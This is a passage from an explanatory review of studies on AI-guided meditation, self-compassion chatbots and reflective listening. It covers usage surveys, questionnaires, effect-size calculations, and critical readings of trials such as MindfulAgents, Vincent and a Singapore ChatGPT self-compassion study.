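# AI-guided meditation, self-compassion and supportive conversation: measured benefits and side effects

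## What these programs do and how their effects are measured

Wellbeing chatbots and robots guide people through psychological exercises or respond as people talk about their troubles. Meditation teachers, therapists and counsellors created most of the exercises for use between people, long before developers put them into phone apps, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and small talking robots. Researchers test whether people who use such a program feel better afterwards than similar people who do not, and whether the AI adds any benefit beyond the exercise itself.

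Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary considerably with the wording of the survey question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of the 2,028 people surveyed had used AI for "emotional purposes" in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, 29.3% of all participants and 47.0% of those in severe distress had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice.

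### The exercises

In a guided meditation, a person follows spoken or written instructions on where to put their attention and what to do when it wanders. Many of the programs teach mindfulness, which means attending to present experience without judging it. A typical instruction is to follow the breath and return to it without self-reproach after noticing that the mind has drifted. Glick, Pirzada and colleagues (2026), in *A fully remote randomized controlled trial of an ultra-brief digital meditation intervention*, taught beginners a similar practice in five steps. The person closes their eyes and relaxes as if about to sleep, stays attentive without straining their eyes, looks into the darkness 8 to 10 inches ahead, silently repeats a calming word, and watches whatever images come up as though they were on a screen. A session lasts ten minutes. Many people find it calming, but in some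 it brings up anxiety or painful memories.

Self-compassion practice aims to help people meet their own failures and pain with the kindness they would show a friend. A standard exercise is the Self-Compassion Break, from a course by the psychologists Kristin Neff and Chris Germer. According to Gillespie's *Self-Compassion Break Script*, it takes about five minutes at first, and learners later use a shorter version whenever they need it. The person thinks of a stressful situation and then says three sentences to themselves, worded in *Exercise 2* as "This is a moment of suffering", "Suffering is a part of life" and "May I be kind to myself". The first sentence acknowledges the pain, and the second is a reminder that other people suffer too. The person says the third with their hands over their heart.

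The Indian Health Service's *Reflective Listening*, written for US clinicians, defines reflective listening as listening carefully and without judgement, then restating what one heard in one's own words. The simplest reflections nearly repeat what the speaker said. In an example from UNC CFAR's *Listening and Depth of Reflections* (2025), a client mentions feeling very anxious today and the clinician answers, "You're feeling anxious." A deeper reflection guesses at something the speaker hasn't said. For example, a listener might say, "You'd rather they didn't know yet," to someone who has stopped answering friends' messages since losing a job. Because the listener does the reflecting, the speaker may feel understood without learning a technique to use alone, so a trial of listening can show a benefit on one measure and none on another.

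### Chatbots and robots

A rule-based chatbot matches the user's button tap or typed message to a branch of a decision tree and shows the prewritten reply attached to that branch. Someone who picks "anxious" might get a breathing exercise, then a question about whether it helped, then one of two follow-ups. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot, the best known of the early therapy chatbots, in 2017 to teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its makers closed the app in 2025. A clinician can check every sentence of a rule-based chatbot in advance, but unexpected messages get poor answers.

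In a generative chatbot, a large language model writes each new reply from the conversation so far and the developer's background instructions. It can build a meditation around a user's argument with a sister that morning, which no decision tree could have covered in advance, but nobody reads the reply before the user does. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Human 2.0?*, use "AI" for both scripted and generative programs and note that research on language-model systems only began to grow substantially in 2024. Older results about "AI chatbots" therefore often concern scripted programs.

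A social robot has a body that sits in the room with the person, and it speaks, turns its head and gestures. Its words may come from a script, a language model or a hidden human operator, so readers can learn little from the word "robot" alone about how the conversation works.

### The questionnaires

Almost all the benefits in this field are changes in what people report about themselves. Trials use a fairly small set of standard questionnaires, most of which have long and short versions.

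| What researchers want to measure | Usual questionnaire | What people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Five Facet Mindfulness Questionnaire | How often they notice sensations, put feelings into words, act with awareness, and let thoughts pass without judging or reacting to them |
| Self-compassion | Self-Compassion Scale | How often, in hard times, they are kind or harsh to themselves, feel connected or cut off, and keep or lose perspective |
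| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they lack companionship or feel left out or isolated |
| Positive and negative affect | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | How strongly they feel each of 20 emotions, such as "enthusiastic" or "nervous" |
| Wellbeing | Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale | How often in the past two weeks they felt, for example, optimistic, useful or close to others |

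Total scores on the Warwick-Edinburgh scale range from 14 to 70. A four-point change means little to most readers, and the same improvement would be a different number of points on another wellbeing scale. Effect sizes are meant to make such results easier to interpret and compare.

### From scores to an effect size

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to get the program or not. In *Effects of an 8-Week App-Based Mindfulness Intervention on Mental Health*, Uwagawa, Adachi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 106 working women to a mindfulness app and 107 to a waitlist. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar at the start, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the program.

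How to interpret the difference depends on the comparison group. People in a waitlist control get the program only after the study. This comparison shows whether the program works better than no program, although people on a waitlist know they are waiting. People in an active control do something else that takes similar time and attention, such as journaling or talking to a general chatbot. Borgdorf, Aguilar-Raab and Holt (2025), in *Effects of a brief online self-compassion training*, gave half of their 200 participants self-compassion training and the other half a generic stress-reduction course. Both had six online sessions in the same format, so any advantage for self-compassion training has to come from its content.

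People who drop out of a meditation course are often those who were getting nothing from it, so analysing only the people who finish overstates the course's benefit. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never opened the app, and estimate the missing scores statistically. Glick and colleagues randomised 299 people, but their primary analysis covered only 238. They lost similar numbers from the two groups (28 and 33), which is reassuring, but leaving out a fifth of the participants still removes part of the protection that random assignment offers.

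In a hypothetical trial, 40 people use a meditation chatbot and 40 are on a waitlist. Both groups start with an average Warwick-Edinburgh score of 44. Four weeks later, the chatbot group averages 50 and the waitlist group 46.

The chatbot group gained six points. The waitlist group gained two without any help, perhaps because exams ended or because people tend to join studies when they feel low. The program's own contribution is the difference between the two changes:

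(50 − 44) − (46 − 44) = 4 points

Researchers call this difference the condition-by-time interaction. A significant interaction means that the groups' changes differed by more than chance would readily explain. A significant effect of time alone means only that scores changed over time.

To get the effect size d, researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If that is 8 points in both groups:

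d = (50 − 46) / 8 = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average chatbot user above about 69% of the waitlist group. With only 80 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.95, so the true effect could be negligible or large.

Some papers report a d for the change within a single group, which can be very misleading. *Effects of mindfulness-based interventions on perceived stress among non-clinical adults* (Rajan, Kumar and Raj P, 2026) pooled 17 randomised trials, 15 of them with waitlists. Stress fell by 0.93 standard deviations in the mindfulness groups, which looks like a large effect, but it also fell by 0.23 in the control groups, and the difference between the groups at the end was 0.53. The divisor can also vary. *Yoga-based meditation improves self-regulation and well-being in medical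 students* reports a d of 0.43 for 37 students whose average score on the Warwick-Edinburgh scale rose from 46.19 to 50.59. That figure matches the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes. Dividing by the ordinary spread of scores, as in the invented trial, gives about 0.64.

### Gains from digital meditation without AI

An AI meditation guide needs to be judged against the recordings, apps and online courses that already exist. The best recent benchmark is *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* (Gordon, Kemp and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 147 randomised trials with 26,391 participants. "Third-wave" here means therapies built on mindfulness, acceptance and compassion. The paper's definition of digital delivery includes chatbots, so the benchmark is not strictly free of AI. Its results are in Hedges' g, which is d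 with a slight correction for small samples (0.5 in the invented trial would become 0.495). Positive numbers mean improvement, and the "inactive" controls are mostly waitlists.

| Outcome | Right after, against inactive controls | Right after, against active controls | Up to 3 months later, against inactive controls | Up to 3 months later, against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
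| Depression | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Stress | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The drop from the first column to the second is the most useful result in the table, because it shows how much a program's measured effect depends on the control group. An AI program that beats a waitlist by 0.4 on wellbeing has done about as well as ordinary digital programs, while one that beats a decent active control by 0.4 would be remarkable. The smaller effects in the second column are also much harder to detect. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.44, and about 700 in each group for an effect of 0.15. The median trial that Gordon and colleagues found had 99 people in total.

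Across all comparisons the wellbeing gain was 0.36, or 0.30 without one self-compassion trial that had reported an effect above 5. General mindfulness programs had a gain of 0.26. Programs without human guidance, the closest match to a chatbot used alone, had a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.49 for guided ones, though the formal test did not show that guidance made the difference. Results varied so much between trials that a new trial could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 1.07. Three to six months after the programs ended, the average wellbeing gain was 0.12 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A smaller pooled analysis, *Effects of Self-Guided Digital Mindfulness Interventions on the Mental Health* of health care workers, similarly found a wellbeing gain of 0.20 across four trials.

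In the trial by Glick and colleagues, a small amount of practice produced a measurable effect. Participants were new to regular meditation and had no recent psychiatric diagnosis, so they were probably in better mental health than many people who bring their troubles to a chatbot. They had one hour of live video teaching from a human instructor and a half-hour check-in about four weeks later, and they practised alone for at least ten minutes a day over eight weeks. Their anxiety and mind wandering fell more than those of the waitlist group. A rough conversion of the test statistics gives a d of about 0.3 for anxiety and 0.4 for mind wandering. These estimates are somewhat high because the analysis had already removed the variation due to people's starting scores. Sleep, heart rate and performance on the thinking tasks did not differ reliably between the groups. The differences in loneliness-related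 and quality-of-life scores were not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The improvements in anxiety and mind-wandering lasted another eight weeks, when practice was optional and there was no longer a waitlist group for comparison. Many participants dropped out, however, and Glick and colleagues caution that their results may mainly apply to people who were able to continue. Outside trials, most users abandon a meditation app within a week of downloading it, according to *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*.

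## Language models that write and guide meditation sessions

A recorded meditation is the same every time, which may be one reason most people give up on meditation apps so quickly. A human teacher can ask how someone's week has gone and adapt the session. Several research groups have tried to get language models to do the same. In the most thorough attempt, *MindfulAgents*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a phone app and tested it in two studies. They mainly wanted to get people to practise more. It is harder to establish whether the extra practice makes people feel better.

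### A session with MindfulAgents

The app teaches Unified Mindfulness, a method that the meditation teacher Shinzen Young developed. Its main technique, "See, Hear, Feel", sorts everything a person notices into three kinds of experience: sights and mental pictures ("see"), sounds and the inner voice ("hear"), and physical sensations and emotions in the body ("feel"). The meditator notes which kind is present, stays with it for a moment, perhaps labels it silently with one word, and moves on to whatever comes next. Someone lying awake over tomorrow's meeting might notice a picture of the manager's face ("see"), a sentence they keep rehearsing ("hear") and a tight stomach ("feel"). They practise observing these parts of the worry without fighting them or needing to stop worrying.

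A session goes like this:

1. The user picks a mood, a goal (such as sleep or public speaking), a technique, a length of 5, 10 or 15 minutes, and more or less guidance.
2. A chatbot offers a short conversation, which the user can skip. It asks how they are now, brings up earlier sessions ("Last time, you were working with feelings of restlessness") and explains terms they're unsure about.
3. The app finds a template script, prepared with meditation experts, that fits the goal, length and level of guidance.
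4. A second language model rewrites the template around the user's mood, the conversation, the chosen technique and summaries of the three most relevant past sessions.
5. Software checks the script's format and ending, and a speech generator reads it aloud. While waiting, the user sees short tips and notes from past sessions.
6. The user gives feedback, which the app stores for next time.

A user who mentions an argument at work may therefore hear about it ten minutes later in the meditation. Some people liked this a lot. Others found it forced when the app kept returning to the same event.

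### Expert templates as a safeguard

Wu and colleagues chose templates after a simpler design failed. They first told GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to act as a meditation coach. It often made things up, strayed from the curriculum and produced text that the speech software couldn't use. Training it on expert-written scripts removed some errors, but it still fabricated guidance.

Four mindfulness experts then helped redesign the system over five months. The final version drafts scripts in advance, using a model trained on the curriculum. The experts edited some of these drafts, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the edited versions. The experts then gave the finished templates what Wu and colleagues call a "lightweight" approval check.

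Experts approve the template but never see the script that the user hears, because the second model rewrites the template on the spot, with only automatic checks afterwards. The researchers also added prompts to detect signs of crisis and replies that direct people to human help. One expert, a psychologist, warned that the system "shouldn't try to 'fix' panic attacks on its own", yet the app has practice scripts for the goal "Panic Attack". Even with an error-free script, meditation can bring up anxiety or painful memories.

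The researchers tested the rewriting step with 12 invented users. Two experts scored the scripts out of 10 without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Training the model raised the average score from 5.72 to 7.76. Adding a reminder of how the chosen technique works raised it from 6.73 to 7.91, and adding the conversation and past sessions raised it from 7.89 to 8.51. The trained model scored 7.76 in one comparison and 6.73 in the next, so the experts were probably scoring each version partly relative to the other one in the comparison. They scored how accurately the scripts followed the method, personalisation and overall quality, but not safety, and they had no human-written scripts for comparison.

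An earlier system had much less protection against fabrication. Its developers adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write sessions based on what each user told it. According to Wu and colleagues, users in a test of only 14 people rated these sessions no better than non-AI ones, largely because the guidance often contained fabrications. *StreAM* (Bennardo, Weber and colleagues, 2026) notes that the participants did find the sessions more personal, even though they didn't rate them as better.

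Some developers use a second model to improve the first one's output. *Generative Multi-Sensory Meditation* (2025) describes a virtual-reality system in which one model turns the user's keywords into a draft and another refines it for clarity and relevance. A second model costs less than expert review, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first.

### The two studies of MindfulAgents

The lab study had 13 participants, most of whom had never meditated or had done so only once or twice. Each tried three versions of the app in varying order, for about ten minutes each: the full system, a version without the opening conversation, and StaticAgent, which played a fixed script that depended only on the user's goal.

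Participants tried all three versions, then rated them from 1 to 5. They rated both personalised versions higher than StaticAgent on engagement, and also rated the full system higher on self-awareness and stress reduction. The effects were very large (r between 0.82 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum). But the stress result comes from a single question answered from memory at the end, rather than from measurements before and after each session. The full system's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version without the conversation, so the study gives little reason to think the conversation itself helped.

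The second study lasted four weeks. In the first two, everyone took the same 14-lesson course. In the last two, 29 people used the MindfulAgents version of the app and 33 used StaticAgent, and they could meditate as often as they liked. Both groups got daily reminders, and their pay didn't depend on how much they practised.

The study began with 91 people, but 24 completed fewer than 11 lessons, three had technical problems and two dropped out. Nearly all of these losses came before the groups' apps differed, so they probably didn't favour either group. But the losses removed many of the people who find it hard to keep going, and 84% of those who remained had meditated before. The study therefore can't show whether personalisation would keep a struggling beginner from quitting.

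| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | MindfulAgents compared with StaticAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Sessions per day, from app records | 0.94 against 0.40 (p = 0.002) |
| Mindfulness | Short Five Facet Mindfulness Questionnaire | Larger improvement (p = 0.023) |
| Mood | Short PANAS | No significant difference (p = 0.917) |
| Anxiety | GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale | No significant difference (p = 0.587) |
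| Sleep | Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index | No significant difference (p = 0.594) |

The effect on practice was r = 0.46, meaning that a randomly chosen MindfulAgents user would have practised more than a randomly chosen StaticAgent user about 73% of the time. The gap didn't shrink over the two weeks. The averages suggest that MindfulAgents users practised more than twice as much, but the difference may be smaller. The MindfulAgents group completed 425 sessions in total and the StaticAgent group 279, or about 1.05 and 0.60 per person per day over 14 days. On those figures, MindfulAgents users practised about 75% more.

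Wu and colleagues report two p-values for mindfulness, which come from different tests according to their results section. The one in the abstract, 0.023, is for the difference between the two groups' changes. The one in the introduction, 0.006, is for the rise within the MindfulAgents group alone, which averaged 4.09 points. Wu and colleagues also list better mood as a benefit in their conclusion. Mood did rise among MindfulAgents users, but the groups hardly differed on it.

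The mindfulness result is fragile because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a simple correction for testing four questionnaires. The effect size of r = 0.32 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.6 or 0.7, which would be respectable. The test statistics fit a sample of about 50 rather than 62, so some people probably didn't complete both surveys. Even 62 people are too few to detect anything but fairly large differences, so the study may have missed small effects of the app on anxiety or sleep.

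The biggest weakness is the comparison app, StaticAgent. A user who chose the same goal twice heard the same AI-written script both times, in a synthetic voice, after a fake delay that matched MindfulAgents' waiting time. One user called it "boring and annoying". MindfulAgents users said they enjoyed finding something different each time, so variety alone might explain much of the extra practice. An ordinary app with a large library of recordings also offers plenty of variety, without any personalisation, although Wu and colleagues argue that StaticAgent resembles most AI meditation products on the market.

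Shawn Fallon and Mathew Polowitz, two of the paper's authors, have email addresses at Equa Health, a meditation company whose app supplied the lesson scripts. This is a good reason to want an independent replication with a stronger comparison, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

### Chatbots that encourage practice

AI can also support meditation without writing the guidance. *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots alongside ordinary instructional videos. The informing chatbot answered questions about mindfulness. The reflecting chatbot asked people what they had learned and helped them plan when to practise.

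In the first experiment, 502 online workers read a short text about mindfulness. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use either chatbot, watch a video, do some combination of these, or do nothing more. Both chatbots increased how likely people said they were to practise. Converting the test statistics gives an effect size (d) of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for each chatbot and about 0.2 for the video.

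The second experiment measured whether people actually practised. Over three weeks, 54 people received ten emails with links to ten-minute mindfulness videos. Half could also talk to Mindy, a new version of the informing chatbot. People in the first experiment had wanted more small talk, so Mindy had the personality of a friendly dinosaur. Half were offered the reflecting chatbot after each video, whether or not they had Mindy. People with Mindy started the exercises at an 18% higher rate and finished them at a 12% higher rate. The reflecting chatbot made no significant difference to either rate, although it had raised intentions at least as much as the informing one.

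These results are less certain than the p-values suggest (below 0.01 for starting and below 0.001 for finishing). The published statistics appear to compare the two groups' average rates across the ten emails rather than individual people. A few very keen participants could raise all ten averages, and the test would count this as ten separate pieces of evidence.

It's also unclear what made Mindy work. Besides giving information, it chatted, was available all day, and nudged people who hadn't done the day's exercise. The reflecting chatbot appeared only after the video, so it couldn't prompt people to start. Many people found it repetitive, and one complained that "It mainly mirrored what I had said." It also couldn't remember earlier conversations, whereas MindfulAgents keeps a record of past sessions and uses people's answers in the meditation that follows, which gives them more reason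 to reply. The Kumar study therefore shows only that this version of reflection didn't get people to practise more, not that reflection is useless.

### More practice and more benefit

Only 20 of the 54 people in Kumar and colleagues' second experiment completed the final wellbeing survey. Those with Mindy, the chatbot that had increased practice, scored higher on two of the five aspects of mindfulness, observing and describing experiences, but no better on stress (p = 0.96) or mood. The reflecting chatbot, which hadn't increased practice, came closer to a statistically significant reduction in stress (p = 0.07). None of these results is reliable, because so few people completed the survey and most of them were the more committed users.

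The extra practice in the MindfulAgents study may have been too little to matter. The gap between 0.94 and 0.40 sessions a day comes to seven or eight extra sessions over two weeks, or about an hour and a quarter of meditation if each lasted ten minutes. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that people need around 160 hours of lifetime practice for a clinically significant improvement in distress and life satisfaction. At 0.94 ten-minute sessions a day, this would take almost three years. Glick and colleagues' eight-week trial suggested that smaller amounts can still help a little, but two weeks is a short time to look for a difference.

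Studies of other health chatbots often, but not always, find that people who use the chatbot more do better. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review, includes a program in which people who checked in at least eight times improved their diets less than people who checked in fewer times. In another program, stress fell most among people who used the chatbot relatively little but had a strong working alliance with it, meaning they felt a bond with it and agreed with it on goals.

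Even where heavy users improve more, heavy use may not be the cause, because people have a reason to come back if they feel better after a session and tend to leave if they feel worse. Developers can also increase use by making an app more entertaining or better company without making the meditation more effective. More sessions are a good sign, but they are no substitute for measuring whether wellbeing improved.

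### Is AI guidance better than a good recording?

None of these studies shows that AI-written guidance improves wellbeing more than a good recording. There is stronger evidence that it can sound as good. Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025), in *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, played clips of mindfulness exercises to 93 people in Germany. In some clips, professionally recorded, an actress read exercises that psychotherapists had written for patients. In others, modern AI voices read text written by ChatGPT. Listeners were about equally willing to use both kinds, and they rated some of the AI voices as slightly more humanlike than the actress. Older synthetic voices did far worse. But each clip lasted only 30 seconds, and the researchers didn't measure wellbeing.

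Personalised AI content may work no better than a simpler exercise. *AI-Generated Personalized Visualization of the Safe Place in Virtual Reality* (Griessenauer, Pfannerstill and Probst, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 60 adults to relax for three minutes in an AI-generated virtual version of their "safe place" or to imagine the place with their eyes closed. Both groups became more relaxed, with no significant difference between them.

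Some newer systems respond to the body as well as to what people say. Bennardo and colleagues built one that starts a meditation when a worker's heart rate rises by 10% and the variation between heartbeats falls by 10%, a pattern that often accompanies stress. A language model then writes guidance in segments of 90 to 120 seconds until the readings recover. Ten university employees tried it for up to an hour and rated it 5.8 out of 7 for reducing stress, but only 4.3 for its timing. The study had no control group, and heart rate can settle when a person stops working and sits quietly. *EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) moved the sensor from a chest belt into an earphone, but presented only a demonstration, with no data on whether it helps.

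The largest reported benefit comes from a randomised trial with 120 anxious university students (Jia, 2026, *Research on the construction of an adaptive mindfulness-based cognitive therapy system*). The program adapts an eight-week course that combines meditation with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Afterwards, anxiety scores averaged 38.26 in the program group and 45.89 in the control group, a d of about 1.3. This is nearly three times the average of 0.47 that Gordon and colleagues found for digital programs against inactive controls. A result this large needs replication. The program also questioned students' negative thoughts, sent them weekly progress reports and adjusted its exercises to their feedback, so the trial can't show how much the AI-written meditations contributed.

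A planned trial at Singapore Management University, *Efficacy of Interactive Audio-based Mindfulness ChatGPT-Powered Intervention on Well-being*, would compare AI guidance with a recording. Its registry entry describes three groups totalling 210 people aged 18 to 30. One group does a 15-minute breathing exercise with ChatGPT, which gives instructions a minute at a time and asks questions such as what sensations they notice in their abdomen. Another listens to a 15-minute recording of mindful breathing. The third talks to ChatGPT while letting their minds wander, which should help separate the benefit of mindful breathing from that of interacting with a chatbot.

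The questions might help people stay focused, or they might interrupt the meditation. One person in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment disliked having to keep their eyes open to read the chatbot's messages. The Singapore researchers plan to measure mood, anxiety and stress as well as attention. In February 2026 the registry listed the trial as enrolling, with no results. With about 70 people in each group, the trial should detect a d of about 0.5, but it would probably miss one as small as 0.15, the average advantage of digital programs over active controls.

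## Chatbots that teach self-compassion

A chatbot can coach someone through a self-compassion exercise or play a friend who needs their kindness. Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tried both in *Caring for Vincent*. They built a rule-based chatbot called Vincent and had 67 people, mostly students, talk to it on Facebook Messenger every day for two weeks. The average participant spent 36 minutes on the conversations in total.

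### The two Vincents

One version of Vincent led people through exercises, some based on Kristin Neff's. It asked them to write down a difficulty, or to find a kinder way to motivate themselves to change and type the most supportive message they could. Some people wrote only a few words, such as "wake up early". Others wrote about studying far from their family and friends.

The other version told people about its own troubles. It said it had forgotten to pay its server fee, although the payment would have taken 0.004 seconds. A couple of days later it admitted that this was a lie. It was running out of money, had just been rejected for a third job and would soon lose the server. It also asked whether it was "the dumbest bot you've ever seen" and whether it was being too hard on itself. One person replied, "The world needs bots like you," and told it to keep applying. Many others gave practical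 advice, such as planning better next time.

Users of both versions mostly chose from preset answers, and nothing they typed changed the story. A few still became attached to Vincent. The main outcome was whether users became kinder to themselves, measured by the Self-Compassion Scale, which they filled in before and after the two weeks and which is scored from 1 to 5. The results below leave out three people who had spent less than 20 minutes with the chatbot.

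| Version | Score before | Score after | Change | p for the change | d within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent led exercises | 3.135 | 3.180 | +0.045 | 0.286 | 0.07 |
| Vincent confided its troubles | 3.137 | 3.257 | +0.120 | 0.029 | 0.2 |

Lee and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that caring for a chatbot can increase self-compassion more than being cared for by one.

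### Significant in one group only

Lee and colleagues compared the two changes directly, which is the test needed to show that one version worked better, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.449). The people who cared for Vincent gained 0.075 points more on a five-point scale than the other group (d of about 0.12). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.27 points, so the exercises may even have worked better.

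A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ. The p-value of 0.286 means that any effect of the exercises was too small or too variable for this study to detect, not that there was none. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) simulated 10,000 trials, each with two groups of 30 people that truly improved by the same amount. A direct comparison between the groups was significant in 4.6% of the trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. In 37.1% of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's wasn't.

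The reason is simple. If each group has a probability P of showing a significant improvement, the probability that exactly one of them does is:

2 × P × (1 − P)

This reaches 50% when P is one half. A similar calculation from the published statistics for Vincent suggests that if both versions had raised scores by the same 0.08 points, exactly one group would have shown a significant rise about 44% of the time.

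The mistake is common in medicine too. Bland and Altman discuss an "anti-ageing" cream that received wide publicity after a trial found a significant improvement in wrinkles among its users (p = 0.013) but not among people using the same cream without the active ingredients (p = 0.11). The difference between the two groups was not significant.

Even the rise among people who cared for Vincent is uncertain. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an increase. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.058. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody knows how scores would have changed over those two weeks without one. Lee and colleagues ranked people by their starting scores and assigned them alternately to the two versions, rather than at random. This made the groups' starting scores almost identical and probably did little harm.

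The paper's larger effects come from subgroups. For the 14 women who cared for Vincent, the reported d is 0.77, but this is calculated by dividing by the spread of individual changes, while the 0.2 in the table uses a different divisor. Calculated the same way as the 0.77, the effect for everyone who cared for Vincent would be about 0.35.

The 36 people who started with below-average self-compassion also improved significantly. People who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing has helped them. Lee and colleagues reject this explanation because high scorers didn't get worse. But judging by their test statistic, high scorers did fall slightly, though not significantly, as would be expected if both groups were drifting back towards the average.

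### The Singapore trial

*Caring with AI* (Chen, Hartanto and Cheng, 2026), a larger and more recent study, tested a generative chatbot in a randomised trial with 220 college students. The researchers presented it at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May. Some students had three brief self-compassion sessions with a customised version of ChatGPT, and the rest were in an active control group. Compared with the controls, the students who used the chatbot became more self-compassionate and less self-critical. They also improved on self-esteem, academic engagement, depression, anxiety and stress.

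This trial is better evidence than the Vincent study because it was randomised, was three times as large and compared the groups with each other. But the conference abstract gives no effect sizes. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would need a d of about 0.27 to reach significance, which is more than the average advantage of digital programs over active controls that Gordon and colleagues found for depression or anxiety. The chatbot may have done better than most such programs, or the analysis may have adjusted for starting scores, which allows smaller differences to reach significance.

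The abstract also omits what the control group did. If the controls chatted with ordinary ChatGPT, the trial would show that the self-compassion content mattered, but if they read articles, the benefit might come from having a friendly conversation. The choice of control can determine whether AI looks useful. In a thesis from Singapore Management University, a ChatGPT-guided breathing exercise did no better than an audio recording on any outcome.

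It's also unclear how long the gains lasted, because the abstract mentions no follow-up. Gordon and colleagues found a wellbeing advantage over active controls, but it had almost vanished within three months. The abstract reports "high adherence" but not how many students dropped out.

### Comforting and laughing with a childhood self

In *Self-initiated humour protocol*, a pilot study at Imperial College London, Edalat, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an eight-week program that teaches people to comfort themselves and laugh at their difficulties. The study followed participants for three months but had no control group. Each participant supplied a favourite childhood photo, which the researchers turned into an animated avatar for a virtual-reality phone app. In the first exercises, participants sing to this child avatar, dance with it and reassure it, and eventually vow to look after it.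 When distressed, they imagine that the child is the one who is upset and comfort it.

In the humour exercises, people first laugh in triumph after small tasks such as doing the washing-up. They then learn to laugh without hostility at their own mistakes, and later at setbacks and old misfortunes. The idea is that an adult who has learned to comfort the child can also invite it to play.

From the third week, a chatbot helped people choose and practise exercises. Edalat and colleagues collected 2,507 replies written by people and checked each one by hand, rather than use a generative chatbot that might produce offensive or false replies. The software estimated the user's mood and picked a reply, giving more weight to empathy if the user seemed unhappy and more to humour if they seemed cheerful. Users generally liked the chatbot's tone, but only 54% agreed that the conversation was engaging,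 and several would have preferred a language model.

Of the 32 people who started, 27 finished. Their median score on the Sussex-Oxford Compassion for the Self Scale, which runs from 20 to 100, rose from 71 to 85 and was still 84 three months later. Both changes within the group were large (d = 1.10 at the end and 0.93 at follow-up). The second figure is labelled r in the abstract, which would put it close to the maximum of 1, but d in the results section.

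The chatbot may have contributed little to the improvement. Participants were supposed to practise for 20 minutes a day, and Abbas Edalat, who invented the method, taught them in weekly video sessions. Two people said they had used the chatbot too little to give feedback on it. In an earlier study, 22 people used the avatar without a chatbot, and the effect size for self-compassion at three months was d = 0.78. Edalat and colleagues point out that their result is larger, but the two programs also differed in other ways, and with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. Without a control group, it's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the program as a whole.

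### How the exercises might work

People often struggle to be compassionate towards themselves, as *Validation of the compassionate engagement and action scales* notes. Vincent and the childhood avatar avoid this difficulty by giving users someone else to comfort. A person who tells Vincent that everyone makes mistakes has practised a sentence they could later say to themselves. Lee and colleagues cite research in which caring for other people increased self-compassion. They also cite a small virtual-reality study in which depressed patients comforted a virtual character, then switched into that character's body and heard their own words of comfort.

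The messages to Vincent partly fit this explanation. The researchers counted 57 expressions of mindfulness, kindness or common humanity (the recognition that everyone suffers and fails) in messages to the version that confided its troubles, and 10 in messages to the version that led exercises. But if practice were responsible, the attitudes people practised most should have improved most. Mindfulness and kindness were the most common in the messages, yet only the common humanity score on the questionnaire rose significantly. That score combined both groups, and the people doing exercises expressed no common humanity in their messages.

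Neff, who developed the Self-Compassion Scale, has proposed a different mechanism. In *Can AI chatbots help us be more self-compassionate?*, she says the wisdom and warmth of ChatGPT's answers about her own difficulties surprised her. She argues that people may open up to a chatbot more readily than to a friend or therapist because it doesn't judge them, has no needs of its own and is available at three in the morning. At first its warmth seemed fake to her. She now compares the chatbot to a mirror, or to a thought outside one's head, because thoughts aren't conscious either but still shape how people feel. On this view, a chatbot can prompt real compassion in the user without feeling any.

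Neff worries that chatbots may take people away from human contact, mentions their harm to the environment, and declines to judge whether AI will be good for humanity overall. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), in *Kristin Neff*, quotes an earlier version of her text, in which she also says that a chatbot can't replace human warmth, community or deep self-inquiry. She supports her case with her own experience and argument, but no trial data.

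Neff recommends asking the chatbot what a kind response to a difficult situation would look like. The chatbot then supplies the kind words, which users have to come up with themselves in the exercises with Vincent or the avatar.

### Learning self-kindness or getting reassurance

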